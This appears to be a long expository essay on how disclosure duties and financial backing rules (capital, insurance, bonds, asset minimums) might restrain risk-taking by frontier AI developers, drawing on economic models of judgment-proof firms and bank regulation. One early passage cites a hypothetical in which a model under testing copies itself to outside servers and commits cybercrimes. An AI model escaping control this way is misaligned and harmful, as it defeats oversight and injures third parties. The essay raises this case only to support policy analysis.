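# Risk disclosure rules and financial backing rules for frontier AI developers

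## Disclosure rules, financial backing rules and the risk they address

Governments can restrain a company's risk-taking without forbidding any particular project. A disclosure rule is a legal duty to reveal risky projects, risk assessments or incidents to the public, to investors or to a regulator. A financial backing rule is a legal duty to hold capital, assets, insurance, a bond or a guarantee against losses the firm may cause. Both rules change the consequences managers face for their decisions. Banks have been subject to both for decades, and drivers, builders and carriers of hazardous waste must often show financial backing. Lawmakers and scholars now discuss both rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

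### Why firms take too much risk

The owners of a company have a reason to take too much risk when they keep the gains from a project and other people bear part of the losses. Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put into the firm, makes this common. If a company goes bankrupt because it owes more than it owns, its creditors cannot take the owners' houses or savings.

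The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He called a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm for which it is liable. Such a party treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them. His example was an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Because the utility can lose at most $100 million, it may build a plant it ought not to build and then spend too little on safety.

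Smaller figures from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) show the size of the gap. Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets is considering a project with a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm to its neighbours. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) is $10,000, but the company can pay at most $100,000, so its expected liability is only $1,000. If the project would earn $4,000 before any liability, the owners come out $3,000 ahead on average. The project therefore goes ahead, even though the owners and neighbours together come out $6,000 behind. The cap on what the company can pay also weakens its incentive to spend on safety. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9% prevents $1,000 of expected harm but saves the company only $100, so owners who look only at the money will not pay $300 for it.

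Poor individuals can be judgment-proof, and limited liability extends the problem to companies with rich owners. Borrowing makes it worse. Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that American bankruptcy law ranks secured lenders ahead of accident victims, so a company funded by debt leaves less for the people it injures. Owners can also dissolve a company and take out the money before a slow-acting hazard is discovered.

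Most writers accept these costs as necessary for raising capital from many investors. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that the trade-off is justified where accident victims are concerned, though they concede that the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, give economic reasons for limited liability but acknowledge that one of the more appealing reasons is incomplete. Creditors may know more than shareholders about a firm's risks and so be better placed to bear them, but this does not explain why limited liability also applies to people who became creditors by being injured.

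Economists use a broader term, moral hazard, for taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss, such as an insurer, a lender or a government that comes to the rescue. It matters who bears the loss, because lenders and customers deal with the firm by choice and can bargain over the danger. Shavell argues that when a firm's likely victims are its own customers, financial backing rules tend to do more harm than good, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the firm a motive to make it safer. This argument depends on customers being well informed. Their bargaining does not protect against third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither fund the firm nor buy from it.

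AI can harm both customers and third parties. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives an example of each. In the customer accident, an AI coding agent introduces a bug into the platform of the firm that bought it, causing widespread shutdowns. In the third-party example, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The victims of those crimes would have had no contract in which to ask for more care.

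### How a disclosure rule is supposed to work

A disclosure rule works through other people's reactions and does not itself make a risky project less profitable. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe an "action cycle" in which the law compels an organisation to publish information, users take it in and act on it, and the organisation notices and responds. If any of these steps fails, the disclosure has no effect.

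The cycle begins with a truthful and complete report, but firms can lawfully leave some things out. American securities law relies heavily on materiality, which asks whether a fact would matter to a reasonable investor in that firm. Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, observes that a very large firm can therefore omit matters that are significant in absolute terms but small relative to the firm. The regime for public companies does not cover large private companies at all.

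Someone must then read and understand the report. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Reporting in confidence to a regulator reduces this problem, because the reader is a trained official with legal powers, but it removes any pressure that investors and customers would have applied.

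Readers must also be able to act on what is disclosed. Investors can sell, lenders can charge more and customers can leave, which economists call market discipline. Shareholders can also vote or sue, and regulators can issue orders. Two American cases in the 2004 paper show why this matters. Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows, where diners can see a poor grade and go elsewhere. Early research found that customers moved to restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. State schemes to disclose medical errors had achieved little by comparison, because errors were hard to verify and patients mostly followed their doctor's advice or went where their insurance allowed.

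Even a reader of disclosures who has power over a developer may not use it to demand safety. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, distinguish "monitoring", in which investors judge a firm's condition correctly, from "influence", in which that judgment leads managers to change course. Prices can therefore be accurate without changing what managers do. Investors may also disagree about how much risk a firm should take. Bondholders want repayment and gain little if a project goes extremely well, whereas shareholders may welcome more risk if the expected return is high enough.

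Lastly, the firm has to change its conduct, which it may do before it publishes anything. Georgiev stresses that insiders know what they would have to reveal and may avoid embarrassing transactions for that reason, while preparing a report can alert managers and directors to problems. Fung and colleagues give the example of American manufacturers who promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before figures on their releases first became public. Such anticipation can make a disclosure rule look effective even when hardly anyone reads the disclosures. But managers who expect no reaction have much less reason to act early. A change in conduct may also fail to serve the law's purpose. Some manufacturers appear to have switched to chemicals that were not on the disclosure list and may have been more toxic.

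If the company with the $4,000 project must publish the 1% risk, its expected liability is still $1,000. Unless lenders, customers, officials or others impose a further cost of more than $3,000, the owners still profit by going ahead. Lenders are unlikely to impose all of that cost, because a lender raises its interest rate to cover its own expected loss, not the neighbours'. The neighbours may read the report, but they have no money in the company to withdraw. This is a serious weakness of disclosure rules wherever the main danger is harm to third parties.

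### The forms of financial backing

Financial backing rules put money behind the risk in advance. They differ in who supplies it and in who can claim it.

| Form | What the firm must do | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirement | Fund a minimum share of its assets with owners' money | The owners first, then lenders |
| Minimum asset requirement | Own assets above a set level before it may carry on the activity | The firm, from its assets |
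| Compulsory liability insurance | Buy cover for harm to others up to a set amount | The insurer, up to the limit |
| Bond or escrow | Lodge money with a third party, or obtain a surety's promise to pay | The lodged fund or the surety |
| Mutual guarantee | Join other firms in promising to pay for harm that any of them causes | The member firms jointly |

Legislators often mix these forms. Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a firm combine insurance with its own assets to reach the required sum.

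A capital requirement is different from a minimum asset requirement. Bank regulators usually set capital as a ratio, so that owners absorb losses before lenders do. A firm with no debt satisfies any such ratio, even if its assets are worth far less than the harm it could do. A minimum asset requirement sets a fixed amount instead. The assets may still be gone by the time a victim wins in court, unless the law also keeps them in place, as an escrow account does.

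Such rules can change what firms do in three ways. The most direct is to give the owners more to lose. If the owners of the example company must put in enough to bring its assets to $500,000, its expected liability rises from $1,000 to $5,000, and a $4,000 profit no longer justifies the project. If a project does go ahead, the $300 precaution now saves the company $500, so it is worth buying.

In Shavell's example, insurance cover of $500,000 costs $5,000 if the insurer charges exactly the expected payout. The company pays this premium whether or not an accident happens, and it also exceeds the $4,000 profit. An insurer that can see whether the company takes the precaution will lower the premium by $500 if it does. If the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, the premium stays the same either way, and the company may become less careful than it was without insurance. A surety that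 charges for a bond faces the same difficulty. Members of a mutual guarantee have a reason to watch one another because each pays for the others' accidents. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks.

Covering half the harm solves only part of the problem. A developer would still go ahead with a project that makes $8,000 in profit under either $500,000 rule, even though the project's expected harm is $10,000.

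Finally, an asset requirement excludes firms that cannot meet it. If the requirement is $500,000, a company that has $100,000 and cannot raise more must stay out of the activity. This makes sense because the firms with the least to lose have the weakest reason to be careful. But the requirement also excludes a poor firm whose project would bring a benefit of $15,000 against an expected harm of $10,000. Shavell treats this trade-off as the central question in setting an asset requirement, and it explains why he finds that the best requirement is less than the full harm.

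Some related reforms help victims without requiring companies to set money aside in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (2025) lists two of them alongside insurance and capital buffers: giving accident victims higher priority in bankruptcy and expanding shareholders' liability.

### Less risk, or less damage

A rule can affect how much risk firms choose to take (its risk-taking effect) and how far losses spread or go unpaid after a failure (its containment effect). It can easily have one effect without the other, but people who praise a rule for "reducing risk" often don't make clear which they mean.

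Suppose the example company posts a $500,000 bond and changes nothing else. The chance of an accident is still 1%, but at least $500,000 is now available for the neighbours to claim, instead of $100,000. The bond has improved containment without changing risk-taking. Now suppose instead that a disclosure rule leads the company to halve the chance of an accident. Risk-taking has fallen, but if an accident happens, only $100,000 is available to the neighbours. A measure can also improve containment while increasing risk-taking. Insurance pays the victims of accidents, but it can make accidents more likely if the insurer cannot observe how much care the company takes.

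In *How To Discipline Financial Markets*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2024) tested disclosure and capital requirements in a laboratory economy where financial intermediaries could make risky investments. Compulsory disclosure of those investments reduced neither risk-taking nor insolvencies. Capital requirements stopped insolvencies from disrupting the rest of the economy, but this containment effect does not prove that they made the intermediaries prudent.

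It is debatable which effect a government should care about more. Shavell suspects that legislators adopt financial backing rules mainly to compensate victims, but he thinks incentives are the better justification because lawsuits are an unusually expensive way to get money to injured people. The case for prioritizing a reduction in risk-taking is even stronger for injuries that no payment can repair. Any study of these rules therefore has to test separately whether firms took less risk and whether less of the damage spread or went unpaid.

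### Why so much of the evidence comes from banks

Finance has the longest record of using disclosure rules and financial backing rules together. The Basel II accord of 2004, an international standard for bank regulation, combines minimum capital requirements, review by supervisors and market discipline through disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Leverage Effect of Bank Disclosures* traces the disclosure part to the Basel Committee's expectation that investors would demand a higher return from a bank they saw as riskier. Banks are also convenient to study because they resemble one another, file detailed accounts every quarter and issue securities whose prices reflect investors' opinions. Bliss and Flannery could match these accounts and prices for 107 American bank holding companies.

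When a bank fails, however, the first losses fall mostly on people who put money into it and whoever insures the deposits, whereas an accident at a frontier AI developer might mainly harm people with no connection to it. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and range from divisions of some of the world's richest companies to young firms that depend on venture capital. California and New York have already enacted disclosure laws for them.

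The largest developers may not be judgment-proof. Trout examined whether developers could pay damages of about $20 billion and found little sign that the richest could not, though he thought smaller ones might be unable to. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. A disaster could cost more, and a developer that can comfortably pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay several hundred billion.

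## What economic models predict for financial backing rules

Economists have built formal models of firms that could do more harm than they can pay for, and used them to predict what a financial backing rule would change. Most of this work builds on Shavell's, and a separate branch deals with banks. These economists agree closely about the problem but differ about the remedy, largely because they make different assumptions about whether owners can put in more money and how much an insurer can observe.

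### Too little care and too much activity

In Shavell's 2005 model, people decide whether to take up a dangerous activity and, if so, how much to spend on care. He expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms as well. Let x be the spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm an accident does. Each extra dollar of care makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The activity is worth having only if the gain from it is at least as large as that minimum cost.

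Shavell assumes strict liability, under which injurers owe compensation for any harm they cause, however careful they were. But an injurer with assets y cannot pay more than y, and so minimises a different sum, x + p(x)min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of the assets and the harm. If y is at least as large as h, the two sums are identical and liability gives the injurer the right incentives. If y is smaller, the injurer spends too little on care, stopping once another dollar would save less than a dollar of their own expected losses. They also count only part of the expected harm when deciding whether to take up an activity, so they may choose activities that do more harm than good. The company with $100,000 in assets counts only a tenth of the expected harm.

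One of Shavell's numerical examples, scaled up so that the harm is $1 million, shows both errors. A precaution costing $24,900 cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%, which prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Each firm has either $500,000 or $200,000 in assets, and a project that would earn either $50,000 or $130,000. With the precaution, either project has a total cost to society of $124,900, including the remaining $100,000 of expected harm, so only the $130,000 project is worth doing.

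| | Firm with $500,000 | Firm with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the precaution saves the firm | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Does the firm buy it for $24,900? | Yes | No |
| Expected cost to the firm | $74,900 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost to everyone | $124,900 | $150,000 |
| Projects the firm accepts | $130,000 only | Both |

The richer firms make the right decisions even though they could pay for only half the harm, but the precaution saves them just $100 more than it costs. The poorer firms skip the precaution and accept every project. Without the precaution, even the $130,000 project causes more expected harm than it earns.

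A negligence rule would change part of this, because a firm would pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed in 1986 that this gives judgment-proof parties a stronger reason to be careful, since taking enough care frees them from liability altogether. In the example, a firm with $200,000 would spend $24,900 to avoid an expected liability of $30,000. But every firm would now accept the $50,000 project too, because careful firms would no longer pay for the accidents they still cause. Courts would also have to work out afterwards how careful each firm had been.

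### What an asset requirement changes

In Shavell's model, a minimum asset requirement helps only by keeping firms out. He treats assets as fixed, so a firm that meets the requirement has as much to lose as before and takes the same care. In the example, a requirement of $500,000 excludes only the careless firms. This blocks no worthwhile projects, because no excluded firm had a project worth more than the $150,000 of harm it would do. If some of those firms had projects worth $200,000, the requirement would block them too, even though they were worth more than the harm.

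In Shavell's model, requiring some financial backing is worthwhile if, and only if, the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. People with no assets have nothing to lose, so they take no care and go ahead however small their gain. A requirement keeps them out, which is worthwhile if their activity does more harm than good on average.

He also proves that the best requirement is always below the full harm. Suppose the harm is $1 million and a regulator lowers the requirement from $1 million to $990,000. The newly admitted firms have 99% of the harm at stake, so they take almost the right amount of care. The only bad projects they accept have gains just short of their true cost, so these projects do little damage. The firms also take on projects that are well worth having, so the first small reduction produces a net gain.

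### Owners who can put in more money

The prediction changes when companies can raise money to meet a requirement, as they often can. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modelled an owner, a lender and a potential victim. As Shavell describes the model, owners respond to an equity requirement by investing more in the firm, which then takes more care because it has more at stake. In the model, the best requirement is the most the owners can invest.

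Pitchford found that making lenders pay for accidents their borrowers cause can make accidents more frequent. Lenders facing this liability charge more for loans, which leaves borrowers with less to lose. In his model, making the lender liable for only part of the harm was most efficient, and an equivalent equity requirement did equally well. Partial liability could still bring the victim more money from the lender than the equity requirement would, so equally efficient rules may differ in their containment effect. In a reply to comments on the paper, again titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that lender liability's perverse effect on accidents is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power.

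Shavell agrees that the best requirement is higher if firms can add to their assets, because fewer worthwhile firms then have to stay out. He expects it to remain below the full harm as long as raising money is costly. If raising money cost nothing, the regulator could set the requirement equal to the harm, and every firm would comply and behave properly. The effect of an asset requirement therefore depends largely on the cost of capital. Firms with willing investors will comply by adding money and may become more careful, while others will have to leave the activity.

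### Accidents that firms can make smaller

In Shavell's model, injurers can make an accident less likely but not less severe. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed the reverse, that the chance of an accident is fixed and care reduces the harm. A factory that cannot prevent lightning but can install sprinklers is in roughly this position.

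Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $3 million of harm, or $1 million if the firm has spent $50,000 on limiting the damage. A firm with $1.2 million could pay for the $1 million accident in full, yet it will not spend the $50,000. With the precaution, its expected cost is $50,000 plus a tenth of $1 million, or $150,000. Without it, the expected cost is only $120,000, because the firm can lose no more than the $1.2 million it owns. The precaution is worthwhile only for firms with at least $1.5 million. In Kim and Koh's notation, this threshold is h(x\*) + x\*/p, where x\* is the best level of care, h(x\*) is the harm that remains, and p is the chance of an accident.

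Below that line, firms take no care at all. Reducing the harm from an accident saves the owners nothing if the accident would still ruin the firm. This undermines Shavell's case for setting the requirement below the full harm, which depends on firms just under the line being almost careful enough. In the example, a $1 million requirement would admit firms that leave the harm at $3 million. Kim and Koh conclude that the best requirement may exceed the harm a careful firm would do. If carelessness is costly enough, the regulator should exclude every judgment-proof party.

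Kim and Koh think driving and construction fit Shavell's assumption. Many activities probably involve both kinds of accident, and a regulator who misjudges the mix could set a requirement much too low.

### When insurance does better than assets

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability insurance unless the law compels them. Shavell gave the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets who faces a possible liability of $100,000. Seventy percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne. An injurer who cares only about average outcomes will therefore buy no cover, and one who dislikes risk will also go without if their assets are low enough.

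Compulsory insurance works best when the insurer can observe care, because the premium then rewards it. When it can, Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best pure asset requirement. He replaces the best asset requirement with an insurance requirement whose premium equals the required assets. The same people stay out, because they cannot afford the premium. Those who enter and need insurance now carry a larger share of the expected harm, so they take more care and turn down more bad projects.

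Requiring insurance for the full harm can still exclude people who would gain a lot from an activity but cannot pay the premium in advance. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, because they can borrow against expected profits. He concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for firms that endanger outsiders, provided insurers can observe how much care the firms take.

If insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, insurance weakens its incentive to be careful in one of two ways. The familiar one is that the insurer pays part of a bill the firm could have paid itself. A firm with $200,000 in assets, a $100,000 liability and $80,000 of cover pays only $20,000. The other is that the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. If the liability is $1 million and the cover is $500,000, the same firm loses everything with or without insurance, so the cover itself does not reduce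 its care. But a $30,000 premium leaves it only $170,000 to lose. Pitchford's borrowers become less careful for the same reason when lenders charge them more.

Insurance may still be the better rule if care makes little difference. Suppose the chance of a $1 million accident is 10% however careful a firm is, and projects earn either $50,000 or $150,000. Only the $150,000 projects are worth doing, because the expected harm is $100,000. A pure asset requirement has to be $500,000 to deter the $50,000 projects, and it shuts out every firm with less than that, even if its project would earn $150,000. Full insurance costs $100,000. Nobody would pay that for a $50,000 project, but a firm with $100,000 can afford it and go ahead with a $150,000 project.

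The result reverses in the example with the $24,900 precaution. The insurance requirement has to exceed about $867,000 to stop the firms with $200,000 from going ahead carelessly, because below that figure a $130,000 project still earns them a profit. But the firms with $500,000 would also have to buy this insurance. Their premium would leave them with less than $463,400 at stake, so the precaution would save them less than $23,200, and they would no longer buy it for $24,900. A pure asset requirement of $500,000 excludes the careless firms and leaves the careful ones with enough at stake to keep buying the precaution.

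Kim and Koh find that allowing insurance also helps when firms control the size of the harm, and that the regulator should usually demand a higher total than under a pure asset requirement. However, they leave out the possibility that insurance makes firms less careful. Shavell mentions a case for forbidding liability insurance, since people who dislike risk may take more care if they cannot insure against losing everything they own. The law already bars insurance against criminal fines.

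### Customers and outsiders

Shavell's view is that these rules tend to do more harm than good when customers are the victims. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, had made the firmer claim that asset requirements are desirable only when the victims are not the firm's customers. The details depend partly on whether customers can observe how much money backs the product. If a company could injure both its customers and outsiders, the case for a requirement would rest mainly on the harm to outsiders.

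### Why bank capital should reduce risk-taking

Models of bank capital start with possible losses to depositors, who lend money to the bank. In many countries the government insures their deposits, so they have little reason to demand a higher interest rate from a risky bank. The bank's owners can then keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds and leave much of the loss to the insurer if it fails.

Suppose a bank has $100 to invest. Safe loans return $106 for certain. A gamble returns $115 with an 80% chance and $60 otherwise, or $104 on average. If the owners supplied $5 and depositors supplied $95 at no interest, safe lending leaves the owners with $11. The gamble leaves them with $20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $16, so they gamble. If the owners supplied $40 instead, safe lending leaves them with $46 and the gamble leaves them with $44 on average, so they prefer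 the safe loans.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, call this the capital-at-risk effect. They add a second influence by letting the bank operate for many periods. A bank that gambles and fails loses its licence and all its future profits, which they call its franchise value. The prospect of those profits makes owners cautious. But capital is expensive in their model, because the owners could earn more by investing elsewhere. A capital requirement therefore lowers future profits and leaves the owners with less franchise value to protect.

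The balance between these effects has an exact form. Let α be the amount that safe loans return per dollar, γ the amount that a successful gamble returns and θ its chance of success. Let ρ be what the owners could earn elsewhere and δ the value they place today on a dollar in the next period. Competition for deposits forces up the interest rate that banks pay, and above some rate they start to gamble. Each extra unit of capital per dollar of deposits changes that critical rate by

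(1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) − δ(ρ − α).

Requiring owners to put up more capital can have two opposing effects. It discourages gambling because the owners lose more of their own money if a gamble fails. But it also lowers the firm's franchise value, meaning the value of its future profits, so the owners have less to lose if the firm fails. If the owners care enough about the future, the second effect is larger and extra capital makes gambling more tempting.

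Extra capital has this perverse effect only under fairly strong conditions. For the loans and gamble in the example, α is 1.06, γ is 1.15 and θ is 0.8. If the owners' discount rate equals the return they require on capital, extra capital encourages gambling only when that rate exceeds 20% a period. At 10%, it makes the bank more prudent.

In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a high enough capital requirement makes banks prudent, but it also makes them hold more capital than necessary. A bank that plans to gamble expects to earn more from each extra deposit, so it has a reason to outbid prudent banks for deposits. They show that combining a capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit rates can always do better than the capital requirement alone, because the ceiling protects future profits. They acknowledge that ceilings also have drawbacks. When American banks could not compete on interest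 rates in the 1960s and 1970s, some competed with free toasters and new branches.

### Why it may push banks towards riskier assets

In *Voluntary Equity, Project Risk, and Capital Requirements*, Haufler and Lülfesmann (2022) reach a perverse result without relying on lost future profits. They start from the fact that many banks hold more capital than the law requires, which they explain by the harm bankruptcy does to managers. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of chief executives whose firms go bankrupt leave the executive job market, with a median lifetime loss of $7 million. Managers therefore value equity as a buffer that may keep the bank solvent after a bad investment.

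In the model, each bank chooses between a safer project and a riskier one that pays more if it succeeds. Managers who choose the riskier project want a larger buffer because they are more likely to need it. If a regulator requires that buffer whichever project they choose, the riskier project is at less of a disadvantage.

An extra unit of equity changes the attraction of the riskier project, relative to the safer one, by

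(pL − pH)[q′(k)D − (1 − q)d].

Here pL and pH are the chances that the safer and riskier projects succeed, and q is the chance that the bank survives a failed project. The equity ratio is k, and q′(k) is the rate at which q rises with k. D is the cost of default to the managers, and d is what the bank owes on each dollar of deposits. The first term in the square brackets is the value of the buffer. The second is the burden of repaying depositors when the bank would otherwise have defaulted.

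The safer project succeeds more often, so pL − pH is positive and the sign of the expression depends on the terms in brackets. If managers have little to fear from default, the burden of repayment is larger than the value of the equity buffer to them. The bank then chooses to hold no equity, and a requirement makes the safer project more attractive, as the conventional theory predicts. If managers fear default enough to hold equity voluntarily, the buffer must be worth more to them than the burden of repayment. A requirement that forces such a bank to hold somewhat more equity then favours the riskier project. A requirement below what the bank already holds has no effect.

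A bank that holds more equity can make riskier loans and still be less likely to fail. Suppose a safer project fails 5% of the time and 60% of those failures bankrupt the bank, giving a 3% chance of default. If a riskier project fails 10% of the time but, with more equity, only 20% of those failures bankrupt the bank, the chance of default falls to 2%. If 40% of the riskier project's failures still bankrupted the bank, the chance would rise to 4%. Haufler and Lülfesmann allow for both outcomes, so a rise in asset risk alone does not show that a capital requirement has made a bank less safe. They cite several empirical studies in support of their prediction, but the wider evidence from banks is mixed.

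### How far the predictions reach

The capital-at-risk effect should apply to any firm whose owners would lose their money in a disaster, but a capital ratio that is sufficient for a bank may be a poor guide for other firms. A bank cannot lose more on an ordinary loan than it lent, so the ratio of capital to assets shows how much of the loss the owners would bear. The harm from an industrial accident can exceed the firm's total assets, so a debt-free firm can satisfy any capital ratio and still be judgment-proof.

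Some predictions also depend on seemingly harmless mathematical choices. *Can Limited Liability Increase Stability for Banks* (Barik and Chakrabarty, 2025) reports that limited liability leads a bank to hold fewer risky assets, the opposite of the usual conclusion. Limited liability caps the owners' losses, which normally makes large swings more attractive. To get a solvable equation, the paper replaces that payoff with a smooth curve on which each extra dollar of wealth is worth less than the one before. An owner who values money this way dislikes risk. The result comes from this substitution, so it gives little reason to doubt the standard view.

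Even a sound model cannot supply the amount of financial backing that the law should require. Shavell assumes that the state knows the size of the harm, how much each level of care reduces the chance of it, and how gains and assets vary across the population. Insurers can estimate some of these quantities for road accidents from long records, but nobody has such records for a kind of accident that has never happened. A regulator can still use the models to identify what to find out first, such as whether firms would respond to a requirement by raising money or by leaving, and whether an insurer could tell a careful firm from a careless one.

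## What economic models predict for disclosure rules, alone and combined with capital rules

A disclosure rule requires less of a regulator than a financial backing rule does, because it leaves people with money at stake to price the risk. Economists have modelled the effects of disclosure mostly for banks. In their models, disclosure usually makes a firm more careful if nothing else changes. But the firm may then borrow more, or lenders may change which firms they fund, and either response can undo the benefit.

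### Lenders who charge for risk

In the earlier example, a bank's owners supplied $5 of its $100, and insured depositors supplied the other $95 and charged nothing for the risk. The bank could make safe loans returning $106 or take a gamble with an 80% chance of returning $115 and a 20% chance of returning $60. The owners preferred the gamble.

Now suppose the $95 comes from uninsured lenders, who accept any terms that repay them $95 on average. If they can see what the bank is doing, they ask a safe bank to repay $95 and a gambling bank to repay $103.75, because a failed gamble would repay them only $60. Gambling then earns the owners $9 on average, while safe lending still earns them $11, so they lend safely.

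If the lenders cannot see the bank's choice, they cannot rely on a promise to lend safely, because owners who owed only $95 would gamble. The lenders therefore ask for $103.75. Safe lending would then leave the owners just $2.25, so they gamble, as the lenders expected. The lenders break even, and the owners average $9 instead of $11. The $2 difference is an agency cost, a loss that arises because lenders cannot check how the borrower behaves. The owners bear this loss, so they may welcome a disclosure rule.

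This is the standard theory of market discipline. It works only if the lenders bear the losses, so publishing the gamble changes nothing if the depositors are insured. Lenders must also understand the report and be able to respond to it. A lender who agreed to a ten-year fixed rate before the report came out cannot respond. König, Laux and Pothier (2021), in *The Leverage Effect of Bank Disclosures*, find that long-term debt at a fixed rate makes a bank less careful whether or not it discloses its risks. A contract that tied repayment to later disclosures would avoid this problem.

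Lenders can also respond by withdrawing their money. In models that follow Calomiris and Kahn (1991), the threat of withdrawal disciplines managers, but it exposes banks to runs that may destroy a sound business.

### How disclosure can lead a bank to borrow more

König and colleagues accept the standard theory for a bank whose borrowing is fixed, but they object that banks choose how much to borrow and that disclosure changes that choice.

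The bank in the model has three sources of money: insured deposits, uninsured short-term debt and the owners' equity. It pays the same insurance premium however risky it is, so it takes all the insured deposits it can get. These do not fund all its loans, and it must renew the short-term debt once before the loans mature. The owners can check borrowers carefully at the outset, which economists call monitoring. This takes effort but makes a sound set of loans more likely.

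Under a disclosure rule, lenders learn whether the bank is good or bad before they renew its debt. In the paper's numerical example, a good bank's loans are certain to be sound, while a bad bank's have a 65% chance of being sound. Lenders renewing $30 of debt would ask the good bank to repay $30 and the bad bank to repay about $46. Without disclosure, both would owe something in between. Disclosure therefore makes being a good bank more profitable, so the bank monitors more for any given amount of debt.

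But disclosure also removes the agency cost, which was the owners' only reason to limit their short-term debt. In the model, they then replace all their equity with short-term debt.

This debt is attractive because the deposit insurer bears part of its cost. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $55 of insured deposits, $30 of short-term debt and $15 of equity. The economy worsens and the value of the loans falls to $60. Insured deposits rank first in law, so if everyone waited, the depositors would receive their $55 and the other lenders $5. But the short-term lenders refuse to renew, so the bank sells loans to repay their $30, leaving only $30 for the depositors. The insurer has to pay the other $25. If the bank had borrowed $45 short-term and had no equity, the insurer would have had to pay $40.

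König and colleagues call this diluting the insured deposits. Lenders who expect to withdraw early accept a lower interest rate, so the owners receive the benefit in advance. Something similar happened in 2008. They cite an estimate that about 70% of the deposits withdrawn in runs on several American banks were uninsured, although most of those banks' deposits were insured.

Dilution also weakens the incentive to monitor. Short-term lenders are more likely to abandon a bad bank than a good one, so a bad bank gains more at the insurer's expense. The more short-term debt a bank has, the less its owners lose if it is a bad one.

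Whether disclosure makes the bank more or less careful overall depends on how much short-term debt it would have had without the rule. If it already had a lot, its debt cannot rise much, so the sharper pricing has the larger effect and the bank monitors more. If its short-term debt was below a certain threshold, the extra debt outweighs the sharper pricing and the bank monitors less than before. In the numerical example, disclosure makes a bank less careful if insured deposits fund 55% of its loans, and more careful if they fund 65%, because the second bank has less room to add short-term debt.

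König and colleagues find two ways to make disclosure work as intended. The first is a tight capital requirement. A bank that already holds the least equity the law allows cannot borrow more, so disclosure can only make it more careful. But most banks hold more than the minimum, which leaves them room to borrow. The second is an insurance premium that rises with the bank's borrowing and with the risk it discloses, so that the owners pay for the dilution. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform that followed the 2008 crisis, moved towards such a premium by leading the federal insurer to base premiums on a bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, instead of on its domestic deposits. This shifted the cost towards large banks that rely on short-term debt.

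A capital requirement strict enough to eliminate uninsured debt would also make disclosure unnecessary. In the model, a bank without uninsured debt monitors equally hard whether or not it discloses, and harder than a bank with such debt. Equity costs the owners no more than debt in the model, so such a strict requirement has no downside. If equity is expensive, as Hellmann and colleagues assumed, a regulator would probably allow some uninsured debt, and disclosure would still be useful.

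### How disclosure can bring bad banks into the market

Disclosure might backfire even without deposit insurance. *Bank capital structure and regulation* (Biswas and Koufopoulos, 2022) models who chooses to run a bank without this insurance. In the model, depositors cannot tell would-be bankers whose projects make money on average from those whose projects lose it.

A bad banker profits only by putting a lot of other people's money at risk, so good bankers can show that they are good by borrowing little. Below a certain ratio of deposits to the banker's own money, a bad banker does better by depositing their own money in a good bank. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of banker behave differently. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds run banks on the same terms.

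An example with invented numbers that fit the model's equations shows how disclosure can move a market from one to the other. In the example, 100 would-be bankers have $1 million each. A good banker's project has an 80% chance of doubling the money invested, a bad banker's has a 40% chance, and a failed project loses everything. Depositors who invest for themselves only break even. Bankers can pocket half the proceeds, which limits how much depositors will entrust to them.

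If 65 of the bankers are good, each of them takes $2 million in deposits and promises depositors $1.50 per dollar if the project succeeds. The bad bankers stay out. The good banks invest $195 million in total at an average gain of 60%, so the economy gains $117 million.

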